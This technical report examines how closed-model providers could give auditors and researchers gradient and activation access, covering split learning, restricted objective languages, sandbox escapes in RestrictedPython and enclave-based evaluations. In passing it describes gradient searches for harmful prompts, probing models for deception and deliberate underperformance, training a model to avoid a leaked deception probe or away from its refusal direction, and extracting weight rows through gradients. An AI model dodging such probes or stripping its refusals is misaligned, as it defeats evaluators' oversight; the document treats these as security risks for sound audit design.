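
| How the researchers reached the model | All papers | Interpretability | Alignment | Evaluation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
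| They or their employer had built it | 32 | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Open-source release | 22 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| API only | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| A combination of these | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

None of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone. Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned a model in some way. Bucknall and Trager showed the use of custom losses and gradients in a bar chart without giving exact figures. They also judged which kinds of access were essential for at least some worthwhile projects. They listed custom losses under three of the four research areas and gradients under only one, robustness, for which they had only seven papers.

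These counts are a poor measure of demand. Researchers choose projects they can carry out, and in August 2023 none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered custom losses or gradients through an API. The sample also leans towards people who didn't need an API, because about half the papers studied a model that the researchers or their employer had built.

Bucknall and Trager's interviews with 12 researchers give a better idea of what people would have done with more access. Six of the researchers worked on alignment, four on evaluation and two on interpretability. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said access had been a major factor in which projects they pursued. One wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI's API at the time supported only supervised fine-tuning. Built-in reinforcement-learning losses like Tinker's would have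 largely met that request.

Requests for access to model internals were harder to satisfy. One interviewee wanted to pass a gradient through a layer to test a hypothesis about how a model stores memories in its weights, but thought this access would amount to exposing the weights. Another imagined an API that would run an optimisation algorithm on chosen parts of the model without showing their values, but expected it to reveal how many attention and MLP layers the model had. A more optimistic researcher thought a provider could return maps showing where a model processes information without revealing the underlying values.

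Bucknall and Trager recommended a research API with log-probabilities, stable model versions, families of related models and at least supervised fine-tuning, with more flexible fine-tuning for trusted researchers who could show a need for it. They left out access to internals because it was sensitive and the methods that used it were immature. Several interviewees agreed that no such method was ready for the largest models. Access to internals is still sensitive, but the argument that the methods are immature is much weaker now that researchers have traced circuits in models with billions of parameters.

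### What auditors have asked for

Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in external audits, where independent experts test a company's model for dangerous behaviour. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor see the weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model. The auditor can then use gradients to search for harmful prompts, attack the model's internal activations directly, and check whether the model represents a particular concept.

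Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with gradient-based ones, but they argue that the two find different failures. Black-box methods often produce prompts in natural language, while gradient-based searches can find strings that look like nonsense and that an auditor would be very unlikely to discover by hand.

Much of this auditing doesn't need a custom objective. Cross-entropy gradients are enough to search for a prompt that makes the model likely to comply with a harmful request. Many attacks on internal activations use the same objective but need its gradient at a hidden layer. For these audits, a provider that returned gradients of a fixed loss would be more useful than one that accepted any loss but returned no gradients.

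But Casper and colleagues went further and proposed "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any white-box procedure through an API but can't copy the weights. This would include gradients of probes, features and anything else the auditor defines. They acknowledged that designing an API both flexible and secure enough was an open problem, and suggested a process for adjudicating a developer's objections to particular requests. They also suggested that auditors who need the deepest access work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

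*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious and treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The audit results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, because some audits may need more than the minimum. The disagreement is over how often they do, and a general preference for "white-box" access doesn't show how often audits need any particular gradient.

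Charnock and colleagues tried to make the options more precise by defining three levels of access for evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. The first is black-box access. The second adds log-probabilities, control over sampling, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. The third adds full access to activations and gradients, along with fine-tuning on a custom loss. They considered the second level clearly feasible for leading companies and the third more experimental.

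The upper two levels overlap. A fine-tuning service at the second level that accepts negative token weights already supports any custom loss on the outputs, so only a custom loss on internals needs something new. Charnock and colleagues don't distinguish between these two kinds of loss, so a company could refuse a custom output loss as "white-box" access even though its existing service supports the same training.

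The risks are just as hard to assign to one level of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rated the dangers of different kinds of access after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The report came from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google, which has an interest in the findings. It rated reading a model's internals as high-risk for theft, and modifying them as the riskiest type of access overall, because an attacker could remove safety training or insert hidden behaviour.

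These ratings offer little support for fixing the loss. Hurel and colleagues count fine-tuning as modification, so an ordinary fine-tuning service that offers only cross-entropy already falls into their riskiest category. Their high rating for theft covers activations and weights together, and the main danger they describe is direct copying of the weights. They don't rate gradients separately. Returning a probe's gradient for one prompt is presumably less dangerous than letting a visitor read the weights, but the ratings don't indicate how much less.

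### Does a duty to provide "gradients" mean anything?

The EU code is the most prominent regulatory text to mention gradients. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signing it is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules underlying the code, including by demanding access to models, took effect on 2 August 2026.

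The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires companies to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". The same standard applies to independent external evaluators. Companies don't have to use external evaluators if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

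The glossary defines "including" more strictly than usual, so that the items that follow it are the minimum required. On its own, this would make gradients compulsory, but the phrase "as appropriate" makes the requirement much weaker. Companies must also consider the security risks of deeper access. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the code, presents gradients as one example of adequate access.

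The clause doesn't specify an objective or what the gradients should be taken with respect to. Under a literal reading, a company could comply by returning the cross-entropy gradient at the input embeddings. Researchers could use that gradient to search for harmful prompts, but not to study what activates a deception probe.

Under this duty, access must still be adequate for the evaluations the code requires. Those evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately underperforming. Suppose an evaluator has a probe for deliberate underperformance and needs to know which part of a test prompt triggers the probe. If the evaluation requires that analysis, access to only a cross-entropy gradient isn't adequate.

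A company could reply that the evaluation doesn't need the probe's gradient. Under the code, evaluators should match the abilities of the people who might misuse a model, and someone who misuses a closed model usually has only the public interface. This argument is reasonable for harmful prompts, though it doesn't account for someone stealing the weights. It is much weaker for deception, where the evaluator is studying the model itself. The code doesn't specify the objective, the layer or who receives the gradient, so the evaluator and the company would have to settle all three in their agreement.

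The code also limits one of the provider's reasons for fixing the loss, because companies may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. A provider therefore can't count on reviewing an auditor's requests afterwards, and has to rely more on restricting the interface or vetting the auditor beforehand.

### What closed-model developers offer

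In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that external evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models. They based this on public information, so they could have missed private arrangements. Companies had given outsiders some of the access that the researchers put in their second level, including log-probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data.

Commercial fine-tuning of closed models doesn't meet researchers' need for gradient access, because OpenAI and Google keep the gradients on their own servers. Tinker came closer briefly in November 2026, while Inkling 2 Small had no open weights, but it also doesn't return gradients or accept objectives defined on activations.

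## Can the researcher compute the objective on their own machine?

A service can support almost any objective on a model's activations without receiving the objective itself. It has to stop the forward pass at a layer the researcher names, send out the activation at that layer, and later accept the objective's gradient with respect to that activation. The researcher's own software computes the objective and the gradient. Tinker's custom-loss call already works this way at the model's outputs, sending out log-probabilities and accepting token weights in return. Doing the same at an internal layer also supports objectives that no loss on the outputs can express.

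### A probe at layer 20

*Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov et al., 2024) reduces such an interface to two calls. One takes an input and returns an activation h. The other takes the same input and an upstream gradient g, which may come from any loss function, and returns the gradient for the trainable weights. A provider could also return the gradient at the input embeddings or at an earlier layer.

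Take a model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 entries, and a linear probe with the score w·h + b that reads layer 20 at the last token of a prompt:

1. The researcher sends the prompt and asks for the residual stream after layer 20 at the last position.
2. The server runs the first 20 layers and returns h.
3. The researcher's machine computes the score and differentiates it with respect to h, which gives w.
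4. The researcher sends w back as the upstream gradient for that layer and position.
5. The server runs the backward pass from layer 20 down to the input and returns the gradient at each token's embedding.

Layers 21 to 80 run neither forward nor backward, so the request takes roughly a quarter of the compute of a gradient that starts at the logits.

The first exchange is optional for this probe, because w doesn't depend on h, but most objectives need it. For example, if the probe converts its score s to a probability σ(s), and the objective is its cross-entropy on a text with label y, the upstream gradient is (σ(s) − y)w, which depends on h through s. With a label of 0, the gradient is 0.88w when the score is 2 and 0.12w when the score is −2.

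The server either keeps the intermediate values of the forward pass in memory while the researcher's machine works, or discards them and recomputes them when g arrives. The calls that Zmushko and colleagues define are stateless, so the server recomputes. This adds a second forward pass through the 20 layers, and both passes must give identical results. If the model uses randomness, the researcher has to supply the random seed.

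### Which objectives this covers

The surrogate method from the output level also works for activations, unchanged. If g is held constant, g·h has the same gradient as the researcher's function f(h) at the current point. The function can be a probe, a sparse-autoencoder feature or a whole neural network that the researcher has trained, and its weights can stay on the researcher's machine. To differentiate the distance between two runs, the researcher collects both activations, then sends one upstream gradient to each run's backward pass. If the provider also allows an exchange at the logits, the researcher can differentiate functions of the raw logits, which isn't possible with only log-probabilities. The researcher can use neurons and attention weights only if the provider names those locations.

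Methods that change the backward pass are harder. The researcher controls the gradient only at the points where it is exchanged with the server, and the server applies the model's ordinary Jacobians between those points. If the server paused after every layer, the researcher could set the gradient to zero at one layer and double it at another. That isn't enough for attribution graphs, which hold attention patterns and normalisation divisors constant inside each layer. To hold the divisors constant, the server would have to pause before and after every normalisation step so that the researcher could carry it out locally, which would require the step's learned scaling factors. Attention would need similar treatment, and each layer would take several exchanges.

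### How much data has to move

A 16-bit activation for 1,000 tokens at width 8,192 takes 1,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 16 MB. The upstream gradient has the same shape.

| Objective on a 1,000-token text | Server to researcher | Researcher to server |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score at one position | 16 KB | 16 KB |
| Any function of one layer | 16 MB | 16 MB |
| Any function of all 80 layers | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB |
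| Any function of all log-probabilities (150,000-token vocabulary, 32-bit) | 600 MB | 600 MB |

The final result comes on top of this, and for a gradient at every input embedding it adds another 16 MB.

At one gigabit per second, a full layer for one text takes 0.13 seconds to transfer each way. A batch of 64 such texts takes about 8 seconds, compared with five minutes for the full set of log-probabilities. So for a single layer, the internal exchange moves less data than the output-level exchange it generalises, unless the output objective involves only a few tokens.

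Compression can reduce the traffic further. In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) halve it by sending the activations at lower precision, and report no noticeable effect on generated text. But small errors can go unnoticed in generated text, and a researcher who compares many small gradients might need the full 16 bits.

### Objectives that span layers or take many rounds

An objective can depend on many layers and still need only one exchange. Suppose f is a function of the activations h_1 to h_L, such as the sum of a probe's scores at every layer. The researcher computes g_l, the slope of f with respect to h_l with the other activations held fixed, and sends the whole set. The server starts at the top with u_L = g_L and adds each gradient as the backward pass reaches its layer:

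u_(l−1) = J_lᵀ u_l + g_(l−1)

J_l is the Jacobian of layer l. The server's backward pass accounts for the effect of earlier layers on later ones, so the researcher doesn't have to. For 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, transferring the data takes about 10 seconds each way at one gigabit per second. If the probes read only the last position, the data shrinks to 1.3 MB.

Experiments that alter the forward pass are much slower. A researcher might want to replace the residual stream after every layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, to see what the autoencoder loses. The server can't start layer 2 until the researcher's machine has returned the new output of layer 1. An 80-layer model therefore needs about 80 exchanges in the forward pass and 80 in the backward pass. A network delay of 100 milliseconds per exchange adds up to 16 seconds, and sending 16 MB in each direction every time takes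 another 42 seconds at one gigabit per second.

Gradients between features cause a different problem because they are so large. For 1,000 features in a 100-token prompt, the gradients at 40 earlier layers total about 66 GB and take almost nine minutes to download. The researcher needs only the dot products of those gradients with the directions of earlier features, but has to download the full gradients if the server can't compute the products.

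Waiting for requests slows iterative methods more than transferring data does. In late 2025, two dependent requests took about 30 seconds on Tinker because of how it schedules jobs. At that rate, a prompt search that needed two dependent requests at each of 500 steps would take over four hours, however little data it transferred.

### Split learning and Petals

Dividing a network between two parties is an established technique called split learning. Gupta and Raskar described an early version in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (2018). In *Split learning for health* (2018), Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues proposed versions that let hospitals train a model together without sharing patient records or, in one version, labels.

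*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to split a language model between a client and a server. In the simpler one, the client runs the first few layers and sends the activations and labels to the server, which runs the rest and computes the loss. In the U-shaped version, the client also runs the last few layers and computes the loss. The server runs the middle layers, sends their activations to the client and receives an upstream gradient, as in the probe example. This doubles the traffic but keeps the labels private, which matters a great deal for language models because the labels are the training text itself, shifted by one token.

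Split learning, however, is meant to protect the client's data from the server, whereas a closed-model provider wants to protect the weights from the client. In the U-shaped version, the client runs the last part of the model, while in a gradient API the client can run any function the researcher writes, and each request can cut the model at a different layer.

Petals is the closest working precedent. Volunteers each host a few consecutive layers of a large open model, and a user's requests pass through a chain of their machines. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the servers run the backward pass through their layers and return gradients for the activations but never update their own weights. The parameters being trained stay on each user's computer, so many users can run different experiments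 on the same servers at once. Petals also connects to PyTorch's automatic differentiation, so a researcher can write an ordinary loss in Python and use the remote layers as if they were a local part of the model.

The system ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on three servers with one A100 GPU each and a gigabit network. While training short prompts for a classifier on batches of eight 128-token texts, it processed about 200 tokens per second in the forward pass and 60 in the backward pass. Each batch therefore took about 5 seconds forward and 17 seconds backward, so gradient research on a model of that size was possible but slow.

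Borzunov and colleagues also measured how the choice of objective affects the hardware a user needs. A two-way classifier needed no GPU. For next-token prediction, throughput was 5 to 10 times lower without a GPU, because Petals has the user's computer do the final multiplication by BLOOM's vocabulary matrix, which covers 250,880 tokens. Probes need as little computation as the classifier. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features at width 8,192 has about 0.5 billion weights. That is one-seventh as many as BLOOM's vocabulary matrix, but still enough that a researcher would probably want a GPU for long texts.

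Keeping the researcher's computation local can slow an experiment. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) compared Petals with NDIF, a research service they built that runs the researcher's operations on the same servers as the model. They tested both on one RTX A6000 GPU over a network of about 60 MB per second. Without any interventions, the two were about equally fast. NDIF was significantly faster at activation patching on 32 examples of indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name, because Petals had to send the hidden states to the user's machine for patching and then back to the server.

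The developers of one of the two systems ran the experiment, and it involved only forward passes. But an objective that uses internal activations should be slowed similarly, because the activations must also be sent to the researcher's machine and the gradients sent back. At 60 MB per second, transferring a full layer for 1,000 tokens takes 0.27 seconds each way. That delay is tolerable once per text but becomes serious if repeated at every layer.

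### Can the objective stay private?

A provider that receives only an upstream gradient may still learn what the researcher is measuring. For a linear probe, the gradient is the probe's weight vector, w. An evaluator who tests a company's model with a deception probe this way would give the company the probe, and the company could then train the model to avoid triggering it.

Zmushko and colleagues studied this kind of leak for training labels. They fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge to classify film reviews as positive or negative, keeping the labels and the loss on the client's side. The upstream gradients fell into two clear clusters, one per label. A server could therefore sort the reviews correctly without receiving any labels, though it would have to guess which cluster was positive.

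Their defence relies on the backward pass being linear in g when the input and the weights are fixed. The client chooses random-looking vectors ĝ_i and secret numbers α_i that add up to the true gradient, and combines the results in the same way:

g = Σ_i α_i ĝ_i, so Jᵀg = Σ_i α_i Jᵀĝ_i

If g is (1, −1) and the client picks the noise vector (100, 50), it sends (101, 49) to one server and (−99, −51) to another. Half the sum of the two results is the gradient for (1, −1), and neither server has received anything close to g. With only one server, the client sends both vectors there and keeps the α_i secret. In a test with two noisy vectors, a classifier trained to predict the labels from the disguised gradients was right at most 50.4% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the model learned as well as before. Each vector requires its own backward pass. The noise also has to be modest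 or the arithmetic precise, because the 16-bit rounding error in a very large vector would be much larger than the small gradient hidden in it.

For a researcher with a fixed probe and a single provider, this protection is weaker than the test suggests. The two disguised vectors define a plane that contains w. If the researcher disguises the same probe with new noise for the next request, the provider gets a second plane that also contains w. In 8,192 dimensions, the two planes almost certainly meet only along w, so the provider can work out the probe's direction. Reusing the same two vectors every time avoids this, but a provider with a similar probe can still check whether that probe's direction lies close to the plane, which a random direction almost never does. Zmushko and colleagues leave open what a provider could learn by combining several training runs.

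Training creates another leak because the client keeps sending updated adapter weights to the server, and as the model learns the task, its activations also separate by label. Zmushko and colleagues counter this by training several sets of adapters and mixing their outputs with secret weights. On film reviews with LLaMA-2 7B, their full method reduced the success of the best attack from 99.3% to 68.9%, where 50% is chance, and the model's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.8%. A researcher who only analyses a frozen model doesn't have this problem. In either case, the provider receives the full text of every prompt.

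### What the provider gives up

This design keeps outside code away from the weights but sends raw activations to the caller. How much this reveals about the weights depends on where in the model the exchange takes place. If a step multiplies x by a matrix W, its backward pass turns the caller's gradient g into Wᵀg. When g has a 1 at entry i and zeros elsewhere, the result is row i of W. Each token can carry a different g, so a caller could copy all the rows of an 8,192-by-8,192 matrix with nine requests of 1,000 tokens. This works wherever the service allows exchanges on both sides of a matrix, for example at an MLP's input and at its neurons before the nonlinear function.

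An exchange at the residual stream between whole layers is much safer because attention and nonlinear functions mix the weights together, although a customer could still train a copy of a layer on many pairs of activations from before and after it. The provider therefore has good reason to offer access to the residual stream, which is enough for probes, features and distances, and to refuse access to neurons and attention weights.

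As with free token weights, the provider can't easily review the objective, because it receives only a text, a layer and an array of numbers. If the array is a plain probe vector, the provider can compare it with directions it already knows, such as one associated with refusing harmful requests. For a more complicated objective, the provider sees only the gradient at one point. The difficulty of review matters most if the server uses the gradients to update the weights. A customer could submit harmless text and train the model to move its activations away from the refusal direction, and a reviewer reading the text would find nothing wrong. The provider would have to test the trained model. If the service returns gradients but doesn't train the model, the remaining dangers are theft of the weights and gradient-guided searches for harmful prompts.

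A provider could limit the leak by returning a few scores per position instead of whole activations. The researcher sends a few vectors w_k, and the server returns the scores w_k·h, where h is the activation at each position. The researcher computes any function of those scores and sends back one coefficient c_k per score, from which the server builds the upstream gradient Σ_k c_k w_k. This is Tinker's scheme with directions in place of tokens. For five probes on 1,000 tokens, the scores take up 10 KB, compared with 16 MB for the activations. The scheme works for probes and sparse-autoencoder features but not for distances between whole activations. Since 8,192 independent vectors would be enough to reconstruct h, the provider would also have to limit how many directions a customer can read from the same text.

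## Can a restricted language let the server run a researcher's objective?

When the researcher's machine computes the objective, the provider must send out raw activations and the experiment must wait for every exchange. A provider can avoid both problems by running the objective on its own server, as long as the researcher writes it in a language too restricted to express harmful operations. The researcher submits a short formula and the numbers it needs. The server checks the formula, evaluates it alongside the model, runs the backward pass from the result, and returns only the gradients listed in the request.

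### A language with five operations

The language below is hypothetical. It has two kinds of input. Named activations are values the provider chooses to expose, such as `resid[20, last]`, the residual stream after layer 20 at the last token. Constants are numbers the researcher uploads. A formula can combine these using addition, multiplication, dot products, ReLU and log-sum-exp (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials). The result must be a single number. A final line, such as `return gradient at embeddings`, specifies what the server should send back.

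| Objective | Formula | Upload |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | `logits[last, a] + (-1) * logits[last, b]` | two token IDs |
| Probe score | `dot(w, resid[20, last]) + b` | 16 KB |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | `relu(dot(e, resid[20, last]) + b)` | 16 KB |

The same operations cover several other objectives. A token's log-probability is its logit minus `logsumexp(logits[last])`. A raw logit, which can't be computed from log-probabilities, is already an input. If a request can contain two prompts, the squared distance between their activations can be written as the dot product of the difference with itself.

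One feature's vector is 16 KB, but a full encoder with 65,536 features is about 1.07 GB, which takes nearly nine seconds to upload at one gigabit per second. A researcher studying one feature usually doesn't need the rest of the encoder. They do need it if the autoencoder keeps only its k largest features and sets the others to zero, because whether one feature is active then depends on all the others. The provider could store such an encoder after one upload and let later formulas refer to it by name.

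Running the formula on the server can also shrink large downloads, such as the 66 GB of gradients for 1,000 features. If the final line of a request could include dot products, the researcher could upload the directions of 1,000 earlier features (16 MB) and receive a million numbers (2 MB) instead of the gradients. The server would still run 1,000 backward passes.

### What the server checks

The language has no loops, so the server can work out the size of every intermediate result before it runs anything.

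| Check | What the server rejects | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted operations | anything except the five operations | running programs, opening files, connecting to a network |
| Shapes | a 4,096-entry probe on an 8,192-entry activation, or a result that isn't one number | crashes, and wrong answers when software silently stretches an array to fit |
| Size of constants | uploads above a set limit | filling memory that other customers share |
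| Running time | formulas that need too many operations | one request delaying all the others |
| Places where gradients may be read | any location missing from the provider's list | direct copying of activations or weights |

The running-time check matters because a short formula can require a lot of computation. An 80-layer model produces 80,000 residual-stream vectors for a 1,000-token text. Taking the dot product of every pair would need about 52 trillion multiply-adds, roughly as many as running a 50-billion-parameter model on the text. The server can calculate this from the shapes alone and refuse to run the formula. If the language allowed unrestricted loops, no check could do this for every program, because there is no general way to tell whether such a program will finish.

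The list of permitted operations stops researchers from running their own code, but it doesn't limit what the results reveal. For example, if h is the residual stream after layer 20, the gradient of `0.5 * dot(h, h)` with respect to h is h itself, so a service that returned this gradient would reveal the activation even if it refused to return activations directly. Similarly, the gradient of one neuron's input with respect to the MLP's input is a row of a weight matrix. Both formulas are short and use only permitted operations, so the provider has to prevent these leaks by restricting where gradients may be read, for example to the input embeddings. It may also need to limit how many gradients a customer can collect.

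### Graph formats and declarative interventions

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not document a differentiable objective language for their closed models, and Thinking Machines, Fireworks AI and Baseten do not document one for the models they host. But existing tools supply several parts of such a language.

Researchers wouldn't have to write the formulas by hand, because machine-learning frameworks can already export a computation as a graph of standard operations. One format for such graphs is StableHLO, which the open-source project OpenXLA maintains to connect frameworks such as JAX and PyTorch to the compilers that prepare programs for particular chips. StableHLO has about 100 operations, with rules for verifying a program and inferring the types of its values. These rules are similar to the shape checks that a gradient API would need.

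StableHLO also promises that newer software will read programs up to five years old, and that older software will read programs up to two years newer. That would help researchers rerun a published objective, if the provider still serves the model. According to OpenXLA's *StableHLO Compatibility*, the promise covers only portable files made in a specific way, not a program's readable text version.

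The server wouldn't need to differentiate the graph. The gradient of f(h) with respect to h doesn't involve the model, so the researcher's software can derive it in advance and export a graph that computes the upstream gradient from h. The server would run that graph and start its backward pass from the result.

A portable format can still be unsafe. StableHLO includes loops, operations that send and receive data, and a "custom call" that runs a function from outside the specification. ONNX, another common graph format, has loops and lets developers add their own operators. A provider would have to accept only a subset of either format.

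With *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), researchers describe an intervention on a model's activations as a set of named fields instead of code. One example sets three entries of the first-layer MLP's output in GPT-2 to zero at the third token. Researchers can save and share these descriptions, and a server could check them field by field.

pyvene doesn't extend this to objectives. In an example that trains an intervention, the researcher computes the logits, chooses a cross-entropy loss and starts the backward pass in ordinary PyTorch. New types of intervention are Python classes too. Wu and colleagues reproduced a well-known study of where GPT-2 XL processes facts in about 20 lines, with Python loops over layers and positions around the declarative part. A remote service could divide the work the same way and leave the loops on the researcher's machine.

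### Scoring rules that the server doesn't differentiate

OpenAI has come closer to running customers' objectives on its servers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader, a rule that scores each answer the model writes. OpenAI's *Graders* describes rules that compare strings, measure the similarity of two texts, ask another model for a score, or run Python. The customer can combine several scores in a formula with five arithmetic operators and eight functions, including `min`, `exp` and `log`. In an example about company security, the formula is `0.5 * compliant + 0.5 * explanation`. The first grader checks a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review"), and the second rates the explanation.

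This formula language is almost as small as the illustrative one, but the server never differentiates the formula. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the service samples several answers, scores them and applies a policy-gradient update. In its simplest form, the update for an answer with score r and probability p follows r∇log p. The score is a coefficient, so the server needs only its value, not its slope. A grader can therefore use an exact string match or the `floor` function, whose slopes are zero or undefined everywhere. A grader also receives only the finished answer, so it can't refer to a probe or a feature.

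Even for scoring text, the menu lacked options that safety researchers wanted. The Alignment Forum post *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* listed four: human graders, fine-tuned models, models from other companies, and arbitrary combinations of code execution and model calls.

The Python grader is more flexible. OpenAI accepts up to 256 KB of code and runs it for up to two minutes with 2 GB of memory and no network access. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists nearly the same limits for the OpenAI models it hosts. Both companies can accept arbitrary code because the grader needs only the model's answer and the matching dataset entry, so it can run on a machine that doesn't hold the weights.

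A provider could treat activations the same way, by copying h to an isolated machine, running the researcher's Python there, and taking back the upstream gradient. This would support any function of the exposed activations without a new language, and the outside code would never share a machine with the weights. The provider would need isolated machines with GPUs for large objectives, and would still have to control what the final gradients reveal. A restricted language is better when the provider wants to batch requests, predict their running time, or see what they compute.

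OpenAI is now withdrawing its graders. It supported reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, which it scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026. It scheduled its separate evaluation platform, which also used graders, to close on 30 November 2026. As of May 2026, Microsoft offered reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini and, in a private preview, on GPT-5.

### Restricting Python

A provider could start with Python and remove the dangerous parts instead of building a small language. RestrictedPython, an open-source package, rewrites a program before it runs so that every attribute lookup goes through a guard function. Zope's *Untrusted interpreters* describes an interpreter built on this package that also rejects `exec`, `raise` and `try/except`. Zope cautions that such an interpreter may not protect against excessive resource use. Jackson (2017), in *Executing Python code submitted via a web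 service*, gives the examples of an infinite loop that occupies the processor, runaway recursion that uses up the memory, and junk files that fill the disk.

People have repeatedly found ways around the restrictions:

- In August 2023, OSV's *CVE-2023-41039* (2023) reported that Python's string formatting let an attacker read any object reachable from the ones the program could access.
- In January 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025) described a bypass that used a bug in Python's own interpreter. The maintainers fixed it by removing support for one kind of exception handling.
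- In July 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) showed that a program could replace the guard functions by giving certain arguments the same names.
- In October 2026, GCVE's *Restrictedpython* listed another escape through string formatting, three years after the first.

Other restricted versions of Python have similar problems. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026) reports a string-formatting escape from asteval, a separate package for evaluating Python expressions.

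The case most like a gradient API involved Agenta, a platform for developing language-model applications. Agenta let users write their own evaluators in RestrictedPython and allowed them to import numpy, the standard package for numerical arrays. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-27952 Agenta has Python Sandbox Escape, Leading to Remote Code Execution (RCE)*, this made it possible to run code on the server. Researchers would want numpy or something like it for almost any objective. Plone, a web publishing system that used RestrictedPython, calls it a "bad idea" in *Sandboxing and RestrictedPython*, part of its legacy documentation.

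The record of escapes from restricted Python is weak evidence against a language with five operations. Almost every value in Python is an object whose attributes lead to other objects, and the guards have to cover all of those paths. The small language has no attributes, imports, exceptions or string formatting, so these escapes wouldn't work in it. The provider's parser and its five routines could still contain bugs, but there is much less code to test.

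### Approval by staff

A provider could also accept ordinary code and have its employees read it first. PySyft, an open-source library from the non-profit OpenMined, supports this kind of review for sensitive data. The researcher writes code against a mock dataset that has the same structure as the real one but random values, then submits the code to the data's owner. OpenMined's *Part 4* explains how the owner reads the code, runs it on the mock data and then on the real data, and approves the request. The reviewer has to look for both malicious code and results that reveal too much.

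OpenMined's *PySyft* promises that, in the strictest setting, no outside code runs on private data without employees observing every line. OpenMined acknowledges that these reviews make researchers wait and take up data owners' time, and it offers tools to approve some requests automatically. Review also doesn't limit what code can do once a reviewer has wrongly approved it. Vulners' *GHSA-CFPG-C974-JFHQ PySyft server-side arbitrary Python execution after code approval* reports that PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier didn't sandbox submitted functions well enough, so approved code could run arbitrary Python on the server.

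In 2026, Google used PySyft to let outsiders test a closed Gemini model, an arrangement announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. Both sides uploaded their material to a secure enclave, a machine whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the cloud operator can't read it.

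*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two sides can also hide parts of their code from each other. A tool called syft-restrict verifies that the hidden parts call only listed functions that can't send data out, such as adding two arrays. Code runs only after both sides approve it. This combines human approval with something close to a restricted language, although the pilot scored the model's answers and didn't return gradients.

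Google's code for running Gemini depended on proprietary routines that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so the evaluators accepted that they couldn't inspect or allowlist all of it. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of the extra computing. Still, an enclave could keep an evaluator's deception probe secret from the company, whereas uploading the probe as a constant in a restricted language normally reveals it.

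With a small language, a reviewer could read a one-line formula in seconds and approve it for any prompt, so a prompt search with 500 steps would need one review instead of 500. The uploaded constants would still be hard to review.

### What researchers lose

The provider can include only operations that it has thought of. The five above can't express the entropy of a prediction, which requires turning logits into probabilities, or the cosine similarity of two activations, which requires a square root and a division. Adding them would be easy, but the researcher has to wait for the provider to do it. NNsight, by contrast, lets researchers write ["ordinary Python against any internal value"](#), according to PyPI's *nnsight*.

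Loops over prompts, layers or optimisation steps can run on the researcher's machine, but each iteration needs its own request. Decisions that depend on the model's activations are harder. For example, to differentiate a probe's score at the first token where some feature becomes active, the researcher would have to find that token with one request and then specify it in a second.

The language also can't change an activation, which limits the conclusions a researcher can draw. Wu and colleagues looked for the gender of a name inside Pythia-6.9B as it completed sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe could read the gender with 100% accuracy from almost every component they tested. Interventions trained to swap the gender worked at far fewer layers and positions. A researcher who could only differentiate probes might therefore study components that the model doesn't use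 for the task. The provider could add interventions in pyvene's declarative style, but methods that change the backward pass inside each layer, such as attribution graphs, would need further options.

Debugging may be the most frequent annoyance. If a feature's gradient comes back as all zeros, the feature may be inactive on that prompt, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or uploaded the wrong vector. On a local model, the researcher would print the activation to find out which. A provider that wants to keep activations private can't allow that, and must keep them out of its error messages too. It could instead publish a small open model with the same names for its activations, much as PySyft supplies mock data, so researchers could catch most mistakes before sending a formula to the closed model.

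## What does tracing a researcher's computation into the model offer?

With tracing, a researcher writes an objective in ordinary PyTorch, as if the model were on their own machine. Software captures that code and runs it inside the model's computation on a remote server. The researcher doesn't have to wait for the provider to add a missing operation, and large activations don't have to cross the internet. But the server has to run much more of the researcher's code.

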